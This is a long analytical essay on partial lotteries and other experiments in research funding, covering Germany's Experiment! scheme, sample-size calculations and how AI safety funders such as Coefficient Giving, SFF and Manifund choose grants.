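The foundation commissioned Röbbecke and Simon to study the scheme. They surveyed 165 grant winners, of whom 123 replied, and interviewed 37. Of those who replied, 88% thought a lottery helps to avoid conflicts of interest and unconscious bias, but 70% saw a danger that it would select weaker projects. About half thought a grant won by lot might bring less prestige. All of these people had won grants, 48 of them before the draw existed. Röbbecke and Simon did not have the resources to survey rejected applicants.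 According to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, which summarises a 2025 talk by the scheme's manager, Ulrike Bischler, the foundation received no complaints from applicants, and jury members who had doubts at first came to accept the scheme.

The foundation also credits the draw with increasing diversity. In *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, an article for the foundation, Knoke reports that women won one in six grants before 2017 and one in four afterwards. Röbbecke and Simon's survey found the same proportions, with women making up 8 of the 48 earlier winners who replied and 19 of the 75 later ones. With numbers this small, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

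The comparison also makes poor use of the design, because it compares the years before the draw with the years after it, when the jury was still choosing half of the winners. Comparing the jury's choices with the drawn projects in the same rounds would have shown the draw's effect more directly, but Röbbecke and Simon do not report that comparison. Knoke adds that more women applied in the last rounds, which could explain part of the rise, but DORA reports that the mix of applicants stayed largely the same.

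The Volkswagen Foundation (VolkswagenStiftung, 2023) wrote that it could not yet say what effect the draw had on the quality of the research. Many results were still unpublished, and it was hard to devise a measure that gave credit for null results and for learning from failure, both of which the scheme explicitly allowed.

The foundation has since become more confident. Bischler told Knoke that 60% of the projects in each group had led to publications, and concluded that the gain in diversity had not reduced quality. According to DORA's summary of her talk, patents and effects on careers were also very similar.

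The jury's favourites were probably not far more likely to lead to a publication than the randomly chosen projects, but the difference could still be substantial. Even if the 60% covers all 117 grants, the true rates could differ by about 18 percentage points in either direction. Counting whether a project published anything also treats a minor paper and a breakthrough alike.

Mutz and colleagues had proposed a fuller evaluation that would have measured researchers' output before and after the decision in four groups: those the jury chose, those it passed over, those who won the draw and those who lost it. They noted that the foundation had never set out a model of what success would look like. They also warned that 30 to 40 grants a year were probably too few for reliable conclusions.

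Even a perfect comparison would not have tested the staff's shortlisting, which removed 475 of the 594 applications in 2017.

### Funding a few rejected proposals

To find out what a screening process misses, a funder has to fund some of the proposals it rejects. Studies that follow only the winners tend to understate how well reviewers predict results, because the winners all had similar ratings. In an analysis of the Austrian Science Fund that Mutz and colleagues cite, reviewers' ratings correlated at 0.26 with later output among funded projects, and at 0.49 once the analysis included rejected ones. But the researchers had to estimate statistically what the rejected projects would have produced, which a funder could observe directly by funding a random sample of them.

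Suppose a funder receives 400 proposals, funds 80 and rejects 320. It then picks 20 of the 320 at random and funds those too, on the same terms. Evaluators later judge all 100 projects against a standard of success the funder set beforehand. If two of the 20 succeed, the best estimate is that a tenth of the rejected proposals, or 32, would have succeeded with funding.

That estimate is very rough, since two successes in 20 are compatible with about 4 to about 100 missed projects. If none of the 20 succeeded, the funder couldn't rule out having missed 40. Ten successes would be alarming, so the sample is better for detecting a bad screen than for confirming a good one.

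Funding a random sample of rejected proposals is expensive, because most of the sample will probably be weak. The funder can reduce the cost by giving near misses better odds than hopeless proposals, as long as it records the odds and adjusts the results for them. It should leave out anything it rejected as dangerous or dishonest.

### Assigning proposals to grantmakers at random

A funder that does not want to give out money by chance can instead randomise who makes the decision. A computer randomly assigns each proposal to one of several grantmakers who know the field well. They have equal budgets and decide in the usual way. Their batches of proposals are alike on average, so if their choices or results differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the grantmakers.

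A funder can learn from grantmakers' choices before the funded projects produce results. Suppose two grantmakers each receive 100 proposals, and about a quarter of all the proposals use laboratory experiments. If such proposals win 18 of one grantmaker's 20 grants and 5 of the other's, the funder learns how much an applicant's chances depend on who reads the application. It must wait for the projects' results to learn which grantmaker is right.

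Grantmakers who share a bias would look alike in this test, even if they were all wrong. The test also measures only how well grantmakers judge the applications they receive, not how well they find people who would never have applied. But it requires no extra reading or grants, and no applicant is chosen or rejected directly by lottery, so it may be the easiest of these experiments to introduce.

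### How many projects a test needs

To compare the average results of two groups, a funder needs roughly this many projects in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups, in standard deviations of the results. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a difference of size d.

| True difference (d) | Projects in each group |
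|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 393 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many projects. With almost 60 projects in each group, Experiment! could reliably have detected only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more.

The difference depends on how good the grantmaker is. If she chooses the top fifth of a pool and her scores have a correlation of ρ with the results, the earlier formula for expected quality implies that her choices should beat the drawn projects by about 1.4 × ρ standard deviations. If ρ is 0.43, the earlier estimate for a single reader, the difference is 0.6 and the test needs 44 projects in each group. If ρ is 0.1, the figure implied by the NIH citation data, it needs about 800. A test with 63 projects in each group would probably miss weak but real judgement. Small tests are still useful for checking strong claims.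 If a grantmaker believes that her choices are a full standard deviation better than the rest of the pool, 16 projects in each group are enough to test this.

Stafford and colleagues worked out what a realistic trial would require at the British programme that funds assessments of health technologies. Middle-ranked proposals would be randomly assigned to either the usual committee or a lottery, and the outcome would be the benefit to patients. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4, the trial would need 132 funded projects in each group. If a fifth of proposals won funding, that would take 1,320 applications. With 180 suitable applications a year, the programme would need 7.3 years to make the awards, and the final results would arrive about 17 years after the start.

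The time needed to make the awards depends heavily on the success rate. If half of the proposals won, it would take about three years, though the wait for results would not change. Stafford and colleagues put the cost of running such a trial at perhaps £1 million, excluding the grants, which the programme would have made anyway.

The paper suggests that funders pool their efforts. Merle Jacob, a professor of research policy who refereed it, replied that real cases with several funders are rare and complicated by differences in the funders' legal powers. She suggested running the trial across several schemes at one funder instead.

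A funder can learn how a draw would change the mix of winners without running a trial, by making its awards as usual and simulating the draw on the same proposals. Stafford and colleagues call this a shadow experiment. It cannot show how the research would have turned out, because projects selected only in the simulated draw receive no money.

### Choosing and rating the results

The funder has to decide what counts as a good result before it sees any. Otherwise it can look through publications, patents and promotions until one supports the answer it wanted. Stafford's definition of a funder experiment requires this, along with a commitment to publish the findings whatever they are. His programme at the Research on Research Institute is developing a standard set of measures for funders' experiments, which should make it easier to combine small studies.

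Publications are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of importance. Many funders care most about breakthroughs, but these are rare. Even if 10% of the projects the jury chose and 5% of those drawn by lottery led to a breakthrough, a test would need more than 430 projects in each group to detect the difference reliably.

Asking outside experts to rate the finished work avoids some of these problems, since they can give credit for a useful failure. They should not know how each project was selected, because they may rate a project higher if they know a jury chose it. They should also come from outside the grantmaker's circle, because raters who share her taste will tend to confirm it. Mutz and colleagues ask whether grant winners should know how they were selected. Not telling them would keep any difference in prestige or confidence from affecting the results.

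Raters disagree about finished research as well as about proposals, which makes the groups harder to tell apart. To compensate, the number of projects has to be divided by the reliability of the ratings. If three raters agreed only as well as the three British reviewers did, with a reliability of 0.4, each group would need 157 projects instead of 63. With nine raters and a reliability of 0.7, each group would need 90. The problem is worse in a field such as AI safety, where it can be hard to tell even afterwards whether a project helped.

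Waiting longer gives raters more evidence, but a grantmaker may have changed jobs by the time the results of her decisions are clear. A rating at the end of each grant would reach her while she could still learn from it. It would also favour projects that produce results quickly, so a funder that wants long-term research would need to repeat the rating some years later.

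## Where individual judgement enters AI safety funding

The fewer people who judge proposals in a field, the more each person's taste can shape the field. AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes, depends heavily on grants from a handful of funders. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend those grants. He calls this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs would raise it to 70–90.

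Hazell wrote that these people directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and would probably direct more than $1 billion in 2026. His estimate for 2026 now looks low. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a regularly updated digest of funders, lists expected giving of about $1.8 billion, although it counts some money twice because funders give to one another. If 30 to 60 people directed that much, each would direct $30–60 million on average.

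| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | 1 |

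Many of these figures are the compilers' best guesses, and the staff column probably includes people who do not judge grants. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave almost three quarters of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

### Who has to agree to a grant

| Funder | Whose agreement a grant needs | What one person can do alone |
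|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | A grantmaker and usually senior staff | Probably reject a proposal |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closing) | One or more fund managers, with a high enough average score | Sink a proposal with a very low score |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Usually one person to admit the application, then at least one evaluator whom the donor trusts | Admit an application, or steer a share of the money |
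| Manifund | One expert with a budget | Make a grant |
| FAR.AI | An expert who nominates the researcher, then FAR.AI | Put a researcher forward |

At Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker who likes a proposal investigates it and writes a recommendation for senior staff. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, grantmakers ultimately make the call themselves, usually with senior approval. (80,000 Hours is a careers organisation. Coefficient is its main funder and used to employ the guide's author.)

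Senior approval is a weaker check than an independent second reading. Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient, says that the people who approve grants often have too little time and context to investigate projects, so the grantmaker has to argue for the good ones. An approver can spot a gap in the argument but relies largely on the grantmaker's account of the project.

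A rejection may need less agreement than a grant, since Hazell and 80,000 Hours mention senior approval only for grants. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for the information that would let him reject a proposal fastest, so he can concentrate on the strongest ones. Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

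AI safety grantmakers seldom calculate a project's expected benefit. Coefficient sets a numerical target for its global health grants, but not for its AI safety grants. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers usually rely on personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. Calculations help with narrower questions, such as how many people will attend a conference.

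The donors have preferences too. Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, has stopped funding some causes that Coefficient used to support. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, so its staff may have to persuade a donor as well as their colleagues. 80,000 Hours notes that donors typically know less about the field and care more about whether a grant excites them personally.

The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. It has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. One fund manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above a threshold, which was 2.9 in 2023.

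That rule made it easier for one person to block a grant than to get one approved. If only two managers scored an application and one gave it +5, the other had to give it more than 0.8 for it to pass. But a single −5 would block an application even if three other managers gave it +5, because the average would be only 2.5. If only the first manager scored an application, that score decided the outcome, though the fund's chair and another official also reviewed the size of each grant.

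The fund is now closing because its managers want to do other work. Its outgoing head, Caleb Parikh, writes in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that he did not want to pass the name to a new team because the fund's track record is "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". In other words, he thinks other competent people following the same procedure might not have made equally good grants.

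Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head and was hiring one other grantmaker when it opened. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) promises quarterly reports on what the fund supports and why, but does not say how many people must approve a grant.

### Dividing the money instead of voting

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. About 86% of its 2025 funding went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. For its main 2026 round, it planned to use 12 evaluators, whom it calls recommenders. Six would work on a general track worth $10–20 million, and three on each of two smaller tracks, freedom and fairness.

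Each recommender estimates how valuable an extra dollar would be to each organisation, and how that value falls as the organisation receives more. The recommenders discuss their views but do not vote. The donor decides how much weight to give each recommender, and software then divides the money.

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) explains the arithmetic for a new platform of that name, which uses the same basic method with several donors. Suppose a donor trusts one evaluator with $300,000 and another with $100,000, and both evaluators want a project to receive at least $100,000. They split that amount in proportion to their budgets, $75,000 from the first and $25,000 from the second. If the second thinks the project should get $150,000, the remaining $50,000 comes from her budget alone.

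A project that would be rejected on its average score can therefore still get funded if one recommender ranks it high enough, and her colleagues can't veto it. The method protects unusual judgements but limits each recommender to a share of the money. If Tallinn trusted the six general recommenders equally, each would direct about $1.7–3.3 million.

Before that stage, an application usually needs the support of a "speculator", someone with a budget for making quick grants. According to Longterm Wiki, which reproduces the fund's description, about 40 speculators have some $20 million between them. Any one of them can approve a grant, which also guarantees the applicant a place in the next round. A recommender can admit an application that no speculator backed, but this is rare.

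More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculator's support. Most applications without that support were never evaluated, so the figure is not the share of applicants who reach evaluation.

The recommenders have little time for each application. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been a recommender four times, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the latest round had over 200 applications and that the fund expected recommenders to spend 30 hours on it. That allows at most nine minutes per application, even if they spend no time in meetings. He has always spent longer, sometimes several times as long, but still found the process "clearly breaking down". Recommenders are only required to skim each application, so an applicant's chances may depend on which recommenders find the first few lines interesting.

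Another recommender from the same round wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the process was slow and bad for everyone involved but the decisions were "moderately good". The recommender guessed that the grants would achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

Lightcone Commons tries to reduce evaluators' workload by letting them ignore applications outside their expertise. It expected to distribute $15–25 million in its first round, with recommendations due in October 2026. Donors can bring their own evaluators, but Habryka personally selects all the others. He asks them to write about their "taste and strategy" so donors can decide whom to follow. The platform thus openly lets donors choose between evaluators' tastes, though mostly from a list that one person has drawn up.

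Donors on the platform can also give individuals a budget for immediate grants. If evaluators later recommend money for the same project, the person who made the early grant gets that money back to spend again. This rewards people for predicting which projects the evaluators will like, and those may not be the projects that work.

### One person with a budget

Manifund goes furthest in trusting individuals, by giving experts, called regrantors, their own budgets and letting them decide alone. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 22 regrantors who have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million in total. Neel Nanda gave $200,000 to Forethought, a group that researches the transition to superintelligent AI, after asking it to apply. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, an Australian group, and was its only backer.

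Regrantors often support the same projects. Of the 20 projects that received the most money in the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, 12 had more than one backer and Forethought had five. Later backers could see who had already given and why, so their support is not independent confirmation that a project is good. But Manifund publishes who made each grant and often their reasons, which makes individual judgement easier to examine there than at the larger funders.

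*We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) describes an attempt to extend this openness to a whole grant round. The site, grantmaking.ai, is a public database of AI safety projects that need money. With Manifund, its organisers opened a $1 million round in June 2026 for grants of $5,000–50,000, which large funders often find too small to be worth evaluating. They promised to publish every application, review and decision, and hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the round succeeded.

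Publishing the rejected applications would be particularly useful, because outsiders could see what the reviewers turned down and later check what became of it. The organisers acknowledge that the site could turn into a popularity contest and that public criticism could harm applicants. Reviewers may also copy one another's opinions if they can read them.

In a nomination-only programme, individual judgement matters before anyone applies, because researchers whom no suitable expert knows cannot be considered. FAR.AI, a research organisation, received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to fund academics and independent researchers. *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI's undated description of the programme, explains that FAR.AI could consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it had too few people to evaluate more. FAR.AI planned to invite public proposals soon.

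In a public call, most rejections can happen at shortlisting. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications to the first round of its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. It invited 101 full applications and funded 60, so about 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came at the shortlisting stage.

None of these accounts mentions a partial lottery. An AI safety funder may still have tried or proposed one, especially since the largest funders publish little about how they choose grants.

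An applicant with six places to apply may also have far fewer than six independent chances, because the funders overlap and treat one another's decisions as evidence. Moskovitz and Tallinn are both donors to Lightcone Commons, where Mowshowitz and some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers are evaluators. 80,000 Hours warns grantmakers that other funders may have had good reasons to pass over a proposal, and Nanda justified one of his grants partly by saying that this concern did not apply.

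### Projects that never compete

In active grantmaking, a grantmaker looks for people and designs projects instead of waiting for applications. She might write a plan for a new organisation and pitch it to possible founders, or persuade an existing group to start something new. For example, Hazell thought the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, was well placed to run a fellowship in practical policy skills, so he suggested the idea and recommended a grant. The institute had already considered a fellowship, but his advice and the money led it to go ahead.

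Another grantmaker travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run an AI safety organisation. Others read new work, find people with interesting ideas and ask them what they would do with a million dollars.

Nobody has published the share of money awarded this way, but it is probably large. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient usually finds its grants through its own research rather than applications. Jake Mendel, who works on technical AI safety there, says he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. Hazell estimates he spent a third of his time on work other than making grants, such as advising organisations and hiring, but doesn't say how he divided the rest. Coefficient recently paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to give staff more time for active grantmaking.

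If a grantmaker thinks of a project, finds someone to run it and recommends a single grant, a lottery cannot replace that decision because there are no other projects to draw from. With a call for proposals, the grantmaker still chooses the subject, but one call can bring in 500 projects, and a funder could draw lots among the good ones.

Grantmakers also change the proposals they receive. Hazell lists several ways, including asking for a different budget, lengthening or shortening the grant, suggesting a new hire, and paying the second half of the money only if the project reaches certain milestones. Some of the influence is unintentional. 80,000 Hours warns that applicants may treat a grantmaker's passing thought as a condition of funding.

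The Transformative AI Fund accepts applications from anyone at any time because it expects many of its best grants to be for projects it would not have known to ask for. Grantmakers who rely on their own search tend to find people they already know how to look for.

### The complaint that nobody writes down the criteria

In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe published a long criticism of AI safety funders' methods. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had sought money from all five funders he examined and had to stop work when its funding ran out. This gave him a personal stake in the argument, but also first-hand experience of the funders' decisions. He had previously spent five years helping to run competitions for homelessness funding.

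His main complaint was that the funders used no formal scoring criteria for most AI governance grants. Open Philanthropy had published a list of considerations, including an applicant's track record and strategic judgement, but weighed them "holistically". In its letter rejecting his group, it gave reasons but no scores or benchmarks. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers did give scores, but each was a single number for the whole proposal, and they had no agreed list of what should earn points.

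In the homelessness competitions, by contrast, a programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Independent judges scored whatever was harder to count, and everyone could see the results. Green-Lowe thought AI safety grantmakers should be free to overrule such totals if they explained why in writing.

He also argued that the grantmakers were too alike. He checked staff biographies and LinkedIn profiles at the five funders and found nobody working on AI safety grants who appeared to have made grants outside effective altruism, the movement that much of this philanthropy grew out of. By his count, people with a research background outnumbered political advocates four to one. He suspected this made the grantmakers favour research over advocacy like his own.

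His third complaint was that grantmakers could not learn from their results. A malaria funder can check whether malaria has declined, but nobody can observe whether a policy paper made an AI catastrophe less likely. A grantmaker may therefore become more confident with experience without becoming more accurate.

He took this further and came close to making the case for a lottery. If grantmakers cannot estimate a project's benefit even to the nearest factor of ten, he wrote, they probably know too little to choose between individual grants. But rather than proposing a lottery, he argued that funders should give priority to every plausible project in the most effective category, which he believed was advocacy.

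His description of informal decisions has held up. More than a year later, 80,000 Hours, which is sympathetic to the funders, described grantmakers' decisions in much the same way. But a brief rejection letter is weak evidence of a careless decision, since grantmakers also write internal recommendations that applicants never see. The biographies identify who makes the decisions but do not show whether other people would have made better ones.

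Written criteria would not remove taste either. Reviewers at the public agencies described earlier scored proposals on set scales and still often disagreed. Scoring each criterion separately would at least show where two grantmakers differed, such as on the value of the idea or the ability of the person proposing it. One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that explicit targets would invite gaming, because an advocacy group judged on how many meetings it held with Congress could arrange hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the meetings' quality.

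### The case for trusting grantmakers

Defenders of the current approach argue that good decisions depend on knowledge that is hard to put on a form. Alex Lawsen, a grantmaker at Coefficient, says the job gave him an inside view of about ten organisations at once. Someone in that position can notice things that an outside reviewer who sees only one proposal would miss, such as five groups proposing to solve similar problems, or a sensible-sounding idea that no longer makes sense.

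Speed can matter as well. Catherine Brewer, also at Coefficient, describes a grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start a new organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thinks a slower funder would probably have lost them.

The defenders disagree about who judges best. Hazell and 80,000 Hours want many more full-time grantmakers. Parikh doubts that a shortage of evaluators' hours is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thinks the field more urgently needs people who notice important considerations others have missed. He also thinks full-time grantmaking leaves too little room to develop such insight. His fund relied mainly on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations. These people may understand the work better, but they are also more likely to know the applicants.

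The strongest evidence for the grantmakers' judgement is their early bets. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project by students who wanted to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme that began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and accepts 4–7% of applicants. It reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

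MATS shows that a small, early grant can have a large effect, but it is weaker evidence of how well grantmakers choose. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, picked the example because it had succeeded. Hazell adds that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe. Without data on the failures and the rejected proposals, nobody can calculate how often grantmakers are right. DARPA's programme managers are hard to judge for the same reason. MATS is also so selective that its participants might have found work in the field without it.

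Berger told the story to illustrate that many of Coefficient's most important grantees "didn't start off looking that way at all". Its grantmakers may have seen promise that others would have missed, or even good judges may be unable to tell in advance which small projects will matter most. In the second case, Coefficient's success would be due more to making many small grants than to choosing between them.

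## Lottery designs open to AI safety funders, and the case against them

A draw needs a pool of competing proposals, so an AI safety funder could use one most easily in an open call for small grants. The $1 million round on grantmaking.ai, which offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000, was such a call. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), it had three named reviewers, and the organisers set aside $100,000 for the site's best commenters to give away. They considered hiding each reviewer's scores from the others but decided against it for that round. The illustration below is a call with the same budget and grant sizes, but with independent scoring and a partial lottery.

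### A call with 300 applicants

Suppose a fund has $1 million, and 300 people apply for an average of $25,000 each, so it can make about 40 awards. It proceeds in six steps:

1. Before the call opens, the fund publishes the marking scale, the rule that turns marks into odds, and the time of the draw.
2. Three people who will not score anything check each application for eligibility and possible harm. If any of them thinks a project could do harm, an outside specialist decides whether it can go on. This step removes 20 applications.
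3. A computer assigns each of the other 280 to two of eight readers at random, avoiding conflicts of interest. Each reader gives a mark from 0 to 5 without seeing the other's, and the fund adds the two marks.
4. Proposals with full marks from both readers win outright.
5. Proposals with a total of 6 to 9 enter the draw, and each point above 5 adds 20 percentage points to their odds. A proposal with a 5 from one reader gets at least a 20% chance, even if the other reader gives it 0.
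6. The fund publishes a coded list of the proposals and their odds, and then makes the draw.

| Total mark | Proposals | Odds | Awards, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| 9 | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| 8 | 15 | 60% | 9 |
| 7 | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| 6, or one top mark | 35 | 20% | 7 |
| Lower | 192 | 0 | 0 |

The fund makes eight awards outright and draws the other 32 from a pool of 80. The draw accounts for 48 of the 260 rejections, or 18%.

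If the fund paid for the 40 highest totals, the winners' average would be about 8.5. Under this design it is about 8.1, and with equal odds for all 88 proposals above the bar it would be 7.3. The loss in quality is smaller than the loss in marks, because much of the difference between marks is noise. If the readers were as consistent as the British reviewers described earlier, the total of two marks would have a reliability of about 0.31. The winners' true quality would then be about 0.13 of a point lower under this design than if the fund chose the highest totals, and almost 0.4 lower with equal odds.

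A pilot at the University of Leeds shows why a funder might want unequal odds. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) describes how the university drew lots in 2023 for part of an internal fund for projects to improve research culture. Pairs of reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 26 new applications. Six applications got six yeses and won outright, and another six got five yeses and entered a draw with equal odds. One reviewer complained that the proposals they had thought best lost, while others that were merely good enough won, and called this "really dissatisfying and wrong".

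The Leeds draw also produced only one winner, because the first project drawn had a large budget and used up the money. A fund whose grants range from $5,000 to $50,000 can avoid this by placing the 80 proposals end to end along a line from 0 to 32, each taking up a length equal to its odds. It then picks a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.35, and funds the proposals at 0.35, 1.35, 2.35 and so on up to 31.35. This produces exactly 32 winners and gives each proposal its published odds. If the fund arranges the proposals from the smallest request to the largest, the total cost will differ from the expected cost by at most $45,000, the gap between the largest and smallest possible grants.

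The random number should come from a source that the fund does not control. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* explains that the charity drew its number from the NIST Randomness Beacon, a public stream of random numbers from the US standards agency, at a time it had announced in advance. Anyone can check such a draw, and the organiser cannot quietly repeat it. Leeds kept the right to rerun its draw if the winners came disproportionately from privileged groups. It never needed to, but such a clause gives the final decision to whoever judges whether the result is acceptable.

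### Who sets the bar

The fund's board sets the bar and the odds before anyone has read a proposal, so nobody can move the bar to let in a particular project. If the readers score generously and the odds add up to more than the money allows, the odds of every proposal in the draw fall by the same number of percentage points. If too few proposals reach a total of 6, the fund carries the unspent money over to the next round.

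A reader could still give top marks to everything she liked, so the fund limits each reader to seven 5s among the 70 or so proposals she reads. She also cannot choose which proposals she gets. But she has a lot of power over each one. If her colleague gives a proposal 4, her own mark can set its chance of funding anywhere from 0 to 80%. With four readers for each proposal and the same overall scale, one reader could usually change that chance by at most 50 percentage points.

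Whoever chooses the readers holds most of the remaining power. The board could reduce that power by asking four organisations with different views of AI safety to name two readers each, and by replacing half the readers every year. The specialist who rules on harmful projects should give written reasons, and applicants should be able to appeal to the board.

After the draw, the fund publishes the number of proposals removed at each step, the marks, the odds and the random number. It also tells each applicant how far their proposal got. Leeds used similar phrases for proposals that failed the quality bar and proposals that lost the draw, and one applicant could not tell which had happened to theirs.

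### When a few grants matter most

Many AI safety funders expect most of their impact to come from a few great successes. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, for example, compares its approach to venture capital in *Our grantmaking process*. If such successes produce nearly all the value, missing one because of a lottery could outweigh any benefit of using the lottery.

A lottery loses more value if someone can recognise the successes in advance. Suppose 20 proposals compete for five awards. One would produce 100 units of value, and the other 19 would produce 1 each. The table compares three rules. The grantmaker could fund her five favourites, give each favourite a 70% chance and every other proposal 10%, or give every proposal a 25% chance.

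| Chance that the big success is among her favourites | She chooses | Weighted draw | Equal draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 25% (no better than luck) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 55 | 45 | 30 |
| 100% | 104 | 74 | 30 |

The figures are averages, since each rule yields either 104 or 5. If the grantmaker is no better than chance at spotting the big success, a draw loses nothing. If she spots it half the time, an equal draw loses almost half of what she would have achieved. A draw produces more only if she is worse than chance, which could happen if the best projects look odd and she prefers conventional ones.

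Both kinds of evidence exist for AI safety, but neither is strong. Coefficient's early grants, such as the one to MATS, had uncertain promise, as Berger also acknowledges in Stanford Social Innovation Review. By contrast, ARM Fund reports that its team was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders were sceptical of such public communication, and that the team now considers this one of its better grants. That sounds like real insight, though a fund's team is naturally more likely to remember the unpopular grants that worked.

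The best reply to this objection is to keep some awards out of the draw. In the call with 300 applicants, a project that both readers recognise as exceptional is certain to win, but if only one of them does, its chance may be as low as 20%. A funder that believes its readers often see merit their colleagues miss should give each reader more power than this design does.

### Projects that could do harm

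A bad AI safety grant can leave the world worse off, whereas venture capitalists can lose only what they invest. ARM Fund worries most about work that speeds up AI progress and projects that make dangerous AI development look safe. Under a strict ranking, a harmful project that the checks missed would still need high marks to get money. Under the lottery in the worked example, a total score of 6 would give it a one-in-five chance of funding.

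More checkers help, but the fund must decide how many have to object. Suppose three people each independently catch 70% of harmful projects and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones.

| Flags needed to reject | Harmful projects missed | Harmless projects rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 14% |
| Two | 22% | Under 1% |

Letting any one person reject a project protects best against harm, but it also creates the individual veto that the lottery was meant to limit. The worked example therefore sends every flagged project to a specialist, who would have to review about 40 harmless ones at these error rates. The real miss rate would probably be higher, since people in the same field tend to overlook the same dangers.

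A fund could also exclude some kinds of work from the draw, such as research that might make AI systems more capable, and discuss each case instead. Ordinary grantmaking does not prevent every mistake either. One commenter on a 2026 post about Coefficient called its grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

### Small pools, and too little time to read

Many calls in AI safety are much smaller than the invented call, and in a small pool, luck can easily produce a lopsided result. If two winners are drawn with equal odds from three theoretical and three experimental proposals, there is a 40% chance that both will be of the same kind. If 32 winners are drawn the same way from 40 theoretical and 40 experimental proposals, usually between 12 and 20 of them will be theoretical.

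Reviewers also have more influence over the odds when the pool is small. One Leeds reviewer knew that each application let into the draw reduced the others' chances. A reviewer who wanted a favourite to win could therefore mark down its rivals. A funder can avoid very small pools by combining two rounds or sharing a call with other funders. With only six candidates, it may be more useful to spend another day reading the applications than to hold a draw.

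A more basic problem is that some AI safety funders have more money than time to spend it. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient writes that when his organisation hires one grantmaker too few, the millions that person would have directed usually sit in an account for another year. A funder that can pay for every proposal above its bar should do so and has no reason to hold a draw.

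But a lottery could help grantmakers ration their reading time. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's grants programme, which is not limited to AI, funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down some good ideas because it could not evaluate them in enough depth. Suppose a grantmaker has 200 plausible proposals and time to investigate 50. She could pick 35 herself and draw the other 15 by lot from the remaining 165. She would still decide which projects to fund, but every proposal would have some chance of a proper reading.

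This draw would also test her first impressions. If, over several rounds, she approved the randomly chosen proposals about as often as the ones she had picked, her first impressions would add little. The fund would learn this within months, without waiting for the projects to finish. Ideally, someone else would make the final decisions without knowing how each proposal had been selected.

### Projects that grantmakers create or reshape

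A lottery cannot replace active grantmaking, which Muehlhauser says Coefficient has shifted further towards. A lottery would also be a poor way to choose founders for new projects, because the grantmaker is looking for the one person most likely to make the project work.

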